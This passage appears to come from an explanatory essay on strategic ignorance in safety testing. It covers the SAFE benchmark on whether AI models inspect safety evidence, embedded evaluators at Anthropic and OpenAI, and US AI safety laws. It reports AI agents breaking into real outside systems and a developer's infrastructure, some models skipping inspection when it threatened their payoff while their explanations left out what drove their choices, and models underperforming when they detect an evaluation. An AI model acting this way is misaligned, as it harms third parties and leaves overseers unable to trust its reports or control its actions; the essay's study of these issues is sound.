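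Neither selfishness nor inattention can be the whole explanation. Giving everyone the information made generous choices more common, so some of the people who avoided it would have acted on it. In the meta-analysis, people who chose to look were about seven points more generous than people who received the information automatically, a difference that wouldn't exist if people skipped it at random.

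These averages also give a rough idea of how the people who avoided the information would have acted if they had been told. Suppose that 60% of people are generous when they receive the information automatically, and that those who chose to look would have acted the same way in that case. Since 67% of the people who looked were generous, about half of those who didn't look would have to be generous when told for the overall figure to be 60%.

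Vu and colleagues consider the results consistent with people seeking excuses to protect their self-image, but a mixture of selfish and inattentive people could produce the same averages. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary the consequences of knowing while keeping the effort of finding out the same.

### Whether AI models inspect safety evidence

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with AI models. Its benchmark, SAFE, puts a model in the role of a professional who must decide whether to deploy a system, such as a clinical director deciding whether to deploy an emergency triage tool. The model first chooses either to inspect safety evidence or to deploy immediately. If it inspects, it learns of a problem and can halt the deployment, proceed anyway, or proceed with a partial fix.

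A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing. The benchmark has 900 environments, one for every combination of:

- five fields of work, including healthcare and cybersecurity
- three probabilities that inspection will reveal a problem (10%, 40% or 70%)
- four levels of severity, from a documentation error to systematic bias against a protected group
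- five conditions for inspecting: a price of 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a warning that a request for the evidence may trigger a mandatory review and cancel the project
- three ways of presenting the evidence: a named report that is directly available, a report that may exist in the records, or background files that may contain something relevant

Tafveez tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, running each environment five times. A named report was available in a third of the environments. When it was, Opus inspected it 96% of the time, Sonnet 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. How the evidence was presented usually made little difference. Depending on the model and the comparison, 74% to 97% of matched environments gave the same result.

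Severity affected inspection rates the most. From the lowest severity level to the highest, the rate rose from 15% to 89% for o3 and from 51% to 98% for Sonnet. The chance of finding a problem had a much smaller effect. As it rose from 10% to 70%, the inspection rate rose from 40% to 53% for o3, from 60% to 74% for GPT-5.5 and from 60% to 81% for Sonnet.

The payoffs suggest that probability should have mattered more. Suppose a problem would certainly make the deployment fail. Inspecting then saves 150 points whenever there is a problem, because the model can halt:

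| Chance of finding a problem | Average saving from inspecting | Prices at which inspecting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points | 0 or 10 |
| 40% | 60 points | 0, 10 or 30 (60 breaks even) |
| 70% | 105 points | All four |

The saving is smaller for less serious problems. If a known problem causes failure less than 40% of the time, deploying still earns more on average than halting, so the inspection can't improve the decision. A model maximizing points would therefore respond to both severity and probability, and wouldn't spend points on a report that was likely to reveal only a documentation error. Opus was more cautious and inspected 85% of the time even at the lowest severity.

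Tafveez found that the models that inspected most often didn't always halt most often afterwards. After inspecting, Opus halted 53% of the time, compared with 71% for o3. But they had inspected different cases. Opus inspected almost every case, and only about half of those, at the two higher severity levels, warranted a halt. o3 skipped most of the mildest cases, so the problems it found were more serious on average. When a problem did warrant a halt, Opus halted every time, while o3, which inspected least, had the lowest rate at 88%.

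### Price, duty and the threat to the payoff

In a further experiment with 50 scenarios, Tafveez separated the points deducted for inspecting from the consequences of inspecting. The model lost either no points or 60 points if it inspected. In some versions it could use its findings however it wished, while in others it had to fix any problem before deployment. Some of the versions that required a fix also included a warning that this could delay or cancel the project.

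| Model | Free, no duty | Free, duty to fix problems and possible cancellation | 60 points, no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |

Price reduced inspection for every model. The duty and the warning together had a large effect only on o3. When Tafveez removed the warning but kept the duty, o3's inspection rate rose from 40% to 86% and Sonnet's from 90% to 96%. Most of the drop therefore came from the warning's threat to the deployment.

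Even the smaller drop that remained may not show an aversion to the duty itself. The version without the warning left out delay and cancellation, both of which earn no points, but it didn't guarantee that the project would go ahead. A model could still guess that a serious repair would take time and put the 100 points at risk.

When inspection cost 60 points, the duty made two models more likely to inspect. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 33% to 47% with the duty alone and to 55% with the warning as well. Opus's rate rose from 72% to 92% and 96%. Someone trying to avoid a duty would inspect less often. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a duty makes inspection seem like part of the normal procedure, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. In the main benchmark, the warning about a mandatory review similarly brought inspection close to 100% for every model except o3, whose rate also rose.

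These results count against the idea that the models avoid safety evidence because they don't want the duty to act on it, though o3 is a partial exception. Tafveez removed the duty from selected cases in which the models had declined to inspect. This changed o3's decision in 64% of its cases, compared with 8% for Sonnet and none for GPT-5.5. Removing the price changed 91% to 100% of decisions for every model. Tafveez chose these cases because the change might matter in them, so the percentages don't show how often a duty deters inspection in general.

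The results don't rule out strategic ignorance in the broader sense, which includes avoiding knowledge that could leave you worse off. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of a problem that would make it fail 20% of the time, and finding the problem would cancel the project. Deploying the system with the problem would still earn 50 points on average. Although the inspection is free, it would lower the expected score by 20 points, so a model that maximized only points would decline it. When o3 declines, it is in much the same position as the developer who stops testing at 2/3.

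The models' explanations can't settle whether they skipped the evidence strategically. A second AI model classified the reasons they gave and never labeled a decision to skip the evidence as strategic ignorance. It checked for that motive first, so those decisions couldn't have been assigned to another category before it was considered. But the label applied only when a model explicitly stated that not knowing was useful, and the models often left out of their explanations things that had changed their decisions.

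Tafveez took cases in which vague background files had led to less inspection and presented the evidence as a possible named report instead. This changed 48% to 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the change. By contrast, when the chance of a problem rose, more than 90% of Sonnet's explanations mentioned the increase, but its decision changed in only 30% of cases.

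The prompts also told the models that they could inspect, what an inspection would cost and how likely it was to reveal a problem. In real work, a model may have to notice for itself that something is missing. SAFE can't show whether models would notice, or whether they would keep looking after an inconclusive result.

### What each experiment isolates

The experiments differ in who makes the final decision and in what could lead someone to stop:

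| Experiment | Who makes the final decision | What the experimenters varied | Reason for stopping it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey's contest | Someone the two sides want to influence | Each side's cost of evidence | Price, and discouragement by a persistent opponent |
| Gesiarz and colleagues' factory game | The participant | Which answer was welcome | Preference for a belief |
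| Dana, Weber and Kuang's game | The participant | Whether the stranger's payoff was hidden | Protecting one's self-image, though selfishness and inattention can look the same |
| SAFE | The model | Price, severity, probability and the consequences of knowing | Price, and the threat to the payoff |

In SAFE, the model that gathers the evidence also decides whether to deploy, so it has nobody to persuade, and no opponent runs more tests when it stops. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model would stop testing while the evidence favored its side, resume when the evidence turned against it, or give up sooner against a persistent opponent. A model that readily inspects when it makes the decision itself might behave differently if it had to win someone else's approval.

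Even in the contest between two people, evidence always cost something, so a leading party that stopped buying might have been protecting its lead or just saving money. An experiment with free evidence could separate these motives. If the leading side stopped while the trailing side continued, the lead itself would be the likely reason. Researchers could run this experiment with pairs of AI models by giving them opposed payoffs, a shared record of results and a decision-maker with a known threshold.

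## AI developers and evaluators with opposed interests

An experimenter can choose the decision threshold and which side starts ahead. For a real AI system, the law and the developer's agreements with its evaluators largely determine both. The default matters first because it sets which side starts ahead.

### Who is ahead before testing starts

In the running example, the regulator approves a system only if the public belief that it is safe reaches 2/3. That belief starts at 0.5, so the developer has to test. If instead the developer could release any system unless the belief fell to 1/3, the starting belief would already be high enough for release. The developer would then run no tests, and whoever wanted to block the release would have to search for evidence.

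The table compares the two rules for 100 systems, half of them safe. As before, tests are free and move the belief in small steps. The regulator loses 50 when an unsafe system is released and 25 when a safe one isn't.

| Default | Who can test | What happens | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Developer only | Testing stops at 2/3, and 25 unsafe systems get out | 1,250 |
| Refusal | Opponent only | No tests, and 50 safe systems stay off the market | 1,250 |
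| Release | Developer only | No tests, and 50 unsafe systems get out | 2,500 |
| Release | Opponent only | Testing stops at 1/3, and 25 safe systems stay off the market | 625 |
| Either | Both | Testing continues until the truth is almost certain | Almost 0 |

The regulator's loss is greatest when release is the default and only the developer can test. Requiring approval halves the loss, because the developer then has to produce some evidence. Letting an opponent run the tests reduces it further, even if release remains the default. The loss depends on whether the side that would lose without further evidence has access to the system.

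American practice is closest to the third row. No law in force requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). The developer also holds the unreleased model, its training records and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can test the public version, but companies use some models internally long before release.

Costs add to the developer's advantage. An outside evaluator has to pay for computing time and for staff who can learn an unfamiliar system, so it may give up early, as the weaker side does in Gul and Pesendorfer's model of an unequal contest. Their result would put the burden of proof on the developer because its costs are lower.

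### Evaluators who want a particular answer

An evaluator that depends on publicity or donations may gain from finding danger. Its best plan is then to keep testing after clean results and stop once it finds harm. In the earlier red-team example, an acceptable system gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of prompts and an unacceptable one to 1%. Suppose the belief that the system is acceptable starts at 0.5 and the evaluator stops at the first harmful answer:

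| Prompt that produces the first harmful answer | Belief that the system is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 10th | 0.34 |
| 139th | 0.50 |
| 459th | 0.83 |

In each case the evaluator can truthfully announce that it got a harmful answer, even though in the last case the full record still favors the system. An evaluator willing to try 459 prompts has a 90% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from an acceptable system, so the announcement is weak evidence unless it includes the number of prompts tried.

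If an evaluator stops too early, the developer can run more prompts, because it still has the system. The evaluator can't do the same when the developer stops too early unless the developer gives it access.

Evaluators can also gain from pleasing the developer. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites experts who worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its assessors and that no payment depends on their results. But the prospect of another contract can still give an evaluator a reason to report favorably. Suppose an evaluator values the next contract at $10 million and expects a 90% chance of getting it after a favorable report and a 60% chance after an unfavorable one. An unfavorable report then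 costs the evaluator $3 million on average, even though its present fee is fixed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it model access and free usage, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It too could therefore lose something if a company ended the relationship. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture, though it considers pooled or government funding preferable, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators.

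### Ending an evaluation early

If either the developer or the evaluator can end the testing, Zhou's model predicts too little of it. Fixing the amount of testing in advance is one way to prevent this. Suppose the developer needs a belief of 2/3 and can run at most 20 of the 60/40 tests:

| Rule | Approval rate, safe systems | Approval rate, unsafe systems | Regulator's loss on 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
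| Developer can stop after any test | 88% | 39% | About 1,130 |
| All 20 tests must take place | 76% | 13% | About 625 |

Many unsafe systems are briefly ahead during a series of 20 tests, and a developer who can stop testing at that point wins approval. If the developer must run all 20 tests, later failures usually erase the lead. But this requirement also rejects more safe systems, some of which would have won approval if the developer had stopped while they were ahead.

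An agreement for six weeks of access works in a similar way if the developer can't cut it short. But after seeing the first results, the developer may still get to decide whether the evaluator can look at something new or come back for another six weeks, and those decisions can depend on what the evaluator has found.

### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, developers had considerable control over what outside evaluators published. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts required an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything. In June 2026, METR (2026) noted that its report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites people familiar with negotiations that autumn who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied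 that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

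Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic employees can talk with them much as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

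These terms help an evaluator that wants to keep testing after a favorable result, because it can follow new leads without negotiating a separate test for each. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and gives some more rights than others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers. It is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of one risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after that review. SecureBio therefore stands to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, even if Anthropic intends to judge only the review's quality.

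### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessment begins with an agreed scope, and the terms differ among the four organizations.

METR will look for misaligned behavior (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have a preliminary agreement on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but the study depends on their settling its scope.

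Apollo Research, which studies whether models might secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

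Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the fullest account of the conditions on its work in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine some of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment. Both sides intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

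The fourth organization, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. It will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training, though it also plans to publish some findings.

| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Limits on publication | Continuing after a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access, with specified exclusions | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Can pursue new questions within its access |
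| METR at OpenAI | One training run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Broader study needs agreement on scope |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert oversight | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say | Can continue within the four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests and models | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI decides on extra access |

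OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics objected that the program falls short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Employees can alert an evaluator to problems it wouldn't have thought to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programs, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

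Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects more broadly that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. In the model's terms, the side that starts ahead decides how far the other side may search. An agreed scope can also exclude a question before testing produces any result, so the missing evidence wouldn't show up as a test that ended early.

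Delay can distort the public record even if every result eventually comes out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Suppose an evaluator finishes one test a month, half the results are bad, and only bad results wait three months. After six months, the public will have seen three good results and one or two bad ones on average. Waiting can protect users from an unfixed weakness, but readers need to know that the delay applies only to bad results.

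### Duties to report and duties to look

American state laws deal mainly with what developers already know or choose to assess. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

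A duty to report incidents does nothing about incidents that nobody detects. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a year. One has good monitoring, so it detects and reports eight. The other detects and reports two. Both comply with the law, but the company that looks less carefully appears safer.

SB 53 also gives large developers a limited duty to look for catastrophic risks. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses these risks, publish summaries of its assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and follow its published framework. It risks a penalty if it promises a test and then skips it. But the developer writes the framework, so it has considerable freedom to choose which tests to promise.

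Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. How much they reveal will depend on whether auditors can run their own tests. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its procedures may miss an important danger that the procedures leave out.

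Three federal proposals would change the positions of the two sides more directly. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of December 4, none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The developer would start behind and have to produce evidence.
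- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Unless the regulator itself required approval, it would have to find enough evidence to act.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would give access to a party that the company hadn't chosen. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

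According to the earlier calculations, an approval requirement works best if someone other than the developer can continue testing after the belief reaches the threshold. Evaluators with access can help even if release remains the default, but only if the government can act on what they find.

### Demanding evidence before regulating

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a government that waits for proof of harm may wait a long time if release is the default and the developer controls the evidence. A high standard of proof rewards companies for not investigating their systems, because the absence of evidence becomes a reason not to regulate them. Casper and his coauthors point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

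They also argue that the available evidence is biased in other ways. Researchers can study familiar, easily measured harms more readily than new or diffuse ones, and much AI research depends on the industry. A regulator that acted only on well-documented risks would neglect some other risks, even if nobody hid anything.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept evidence-based policy, but they want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. These include registering models, having independent parties assess risks, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping documents that investigators can examine. Most of these rules don't restrict what a developer may build. Casper and his co-authors argue that a government therefore needs less evidence to justify them than to ban or limit a system.

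They were replying to a growing demand that AI regulation rest on science. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, in 2024, he objected partly because it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and capabilities were heading. That year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called for a scientific basis for regulation in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Rules based on guesses can impose high costs, address the wrong danger and be hard to repeal. In the example with 100 systems, a regulator that blocked every system without testing would keep out all 50 safe ones.

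Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency and better monitoring of deployed systems, so the two positions overlap. They differ more sharply on what a government should do before the evidence is available.

The two-party model suggests that a high standard of proof can help or hurt, depending on whether an opponent can test the system. Suppose release is the default and the regulator can block a system only when the belief in its safety falls to 0.1 instead of 1/3. If an opponent can test freely, the regulator still blocks all 50 unsafe systems but only about six safe ones instead of 25, which reduces its loss from 625 to about 140. If the opponent has no access, all 50 unsafe systems are released under either standard.

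This supports putting access first. But the calculation assumes that tests are free and eventually reveal the truth. For a rare catastrophe, or one that no available test can detect, access may not produce enough evidence in time. Following evidence-seeking rules also takes staff and money, and can expose sensitive information. A company can also fill in every required document without testing the most worrying question.

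### Developers that found bad news and published it

Anthropic has repeatedly investigated its own failures, which a developer that already leads and cares only about release would have little reason to do. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also contributed to the break-ins by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

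A month later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Publishing these findings gave regulators and customers new reasons for concern.

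The timing weakens the incidents as evidence against the theory. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and public concern about such behavior was already high. A company that expects people to suspect the worst may be the trailing side, with more to gain from investigating. The outside organizations whose systems Claude had entered could also have revealed the incidents, and earlier silence would then have looked worse.

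OpenAI's new assessments also followed bad news. California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack in the same week that it announced them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general describing the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI had also agreed with the White House to outside assessments of its safety controls.

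Some earlier investigations are harder to explain this way. From February to March 2026, before the summer's incidents, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that companies' own AI agents might act against them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, and all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models. None had an obvious recent scandal of this kind to answer for.

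But they also had little to lose immediately. No regulator was waiting for the report to decide whether to approve a release, so a bad result was unlikely to change a decision. In the theory, an advocate avoids tests only when it has something to lose. A company that cooperates when no decision is near may behave differently when one unfavorable result could stop a launch.

Engineers also need to know when their systems fail. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down the service that ran training jobs and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Ignoring the problem would have left OpenAI's own research exposed.

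This motive is strongest when a company can repair a fault before it affects a decision. Suppose a developer's system has a 69% chance of being safe. Release is worth 100, an unsafe release will later cost the developer 60, and a repair would cost 20. A free, perfect private test saves the developer about 12 on average, because the developer can repair any fault and still release the system. If the same test is public and a bad result ends the release, the test costs the developer about 12 on average. Engineers may therefore test thoroughly during development while the company resists one more public test just before release.

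Customers can also put pressure on developers. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files may refuse to buy from a developer that can't explain earlier failures. Like the fines discussed earlier, the threat of lost sales or liability must be large enough to change the developer's choice.

Part of a company can also have an interest in continuing the search. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's governance, quotes testimony that the company's Safety and Security Committee formally requested two model delays. At other times, the committee's requests for more data before a final review delayed a model. A committee that can insist on more evidence may keep the search going after the product team wants to stop. The testimony doesn't show how favorable the evidence was when the committee asked for more.

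### A result close to a threshold

Anthropic's relationship with METR also provides evidence from a case where the exact result mattered. The company's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

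In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models available in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance by itself, and the estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish the two. Even so, Anthropic's public wording placed the company on the favorable side of the threshold and left out much of its own doubt.

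The case is evidence both for and against the theory. It fits the prediction that a company has most reason to manage information near a threshold. But Anthropic could have chosen not to ask for an investigation, and instead it invited METR to investigate, gave it the private report and internal data, and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

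In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers still couldn't check it. The assessment was an earlier project, separate from the embedded access announced in October, and its terms allowed Anthropic to redact any nonpublic information. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster and so increase the risk.

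That explanation may be correct, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered. But when the redacted details bear on both safety and competition, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment instead of the fully shared evidence that most of the earlier models assume.

### Records that could reveal why testing stopped

Strategic stopping leaves a different pattern from stopping because of a deadline or lack of money. To see that pattern, outsiders would need a record of each planned test, its date, the system version, the result, and what the evaluator wanted to do next. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations that covers what developers test, how they test it and how the results affect decisions. A record of stopping would also have to include tests that someone planned or requested but nobody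 ran.

| Reason for stopping | Pattern in the records |
|---|---|
| Protecting a lead | Testing stops more often after passes, especially just past a threshold |
| A deadline | Testing stops on a date set before the results, whatever the last one was |
| Cost | Testing stops when money runs out or the next test is expensive, after passes and failures alike |
| Enough evidence | Testing stops after strong evidence in either direction |

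The simplest check is to compare how often a company tests again after a failure with how often it does after a pass. Suppose it tests again after 45 of 50 failures but only 30 of 50 passes, a gap of 30 percentage points. If results had no effect on the decision to test again, a gap of 17 points or more would appear in only about one in 20 such records, so a 30-point gap would be very unlikely.

Such a gap wouldn't prove a strategic motive. After a failure, engineers often repair the system and then test the repair, which is good practice. A disinterested tester might also double-check a surprising failure while accepting an expected pass. A fair comparison would therefore separate repeat tests of the same version from tests of a repaired one, and match decisions by distance from the threshold and by the time and money left.

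Outside events could also lead a developer to resume testing. If bad news from another company lowers confidence in all AI systems, a developer that was ahead may now be behind. The theory predicts that it will then test again, even if its budget and deadlines haven't changed. A developer limited only by money would have no new reason to test. If a system responds to being tested, for example by underperforming when it detects an evaluation, every result is less informative.

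Transluce has promised a useful part of such a record. Its report on OpenAI will list the access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If it also dates each request and records what it had found by then, readers could check whether OpenAI became less willing to grant access after worrying results or after reassuring ones. One six-week pilot will probably include too few requests to settle the question, but several evaluators using the same format could collect enough cases to test it.
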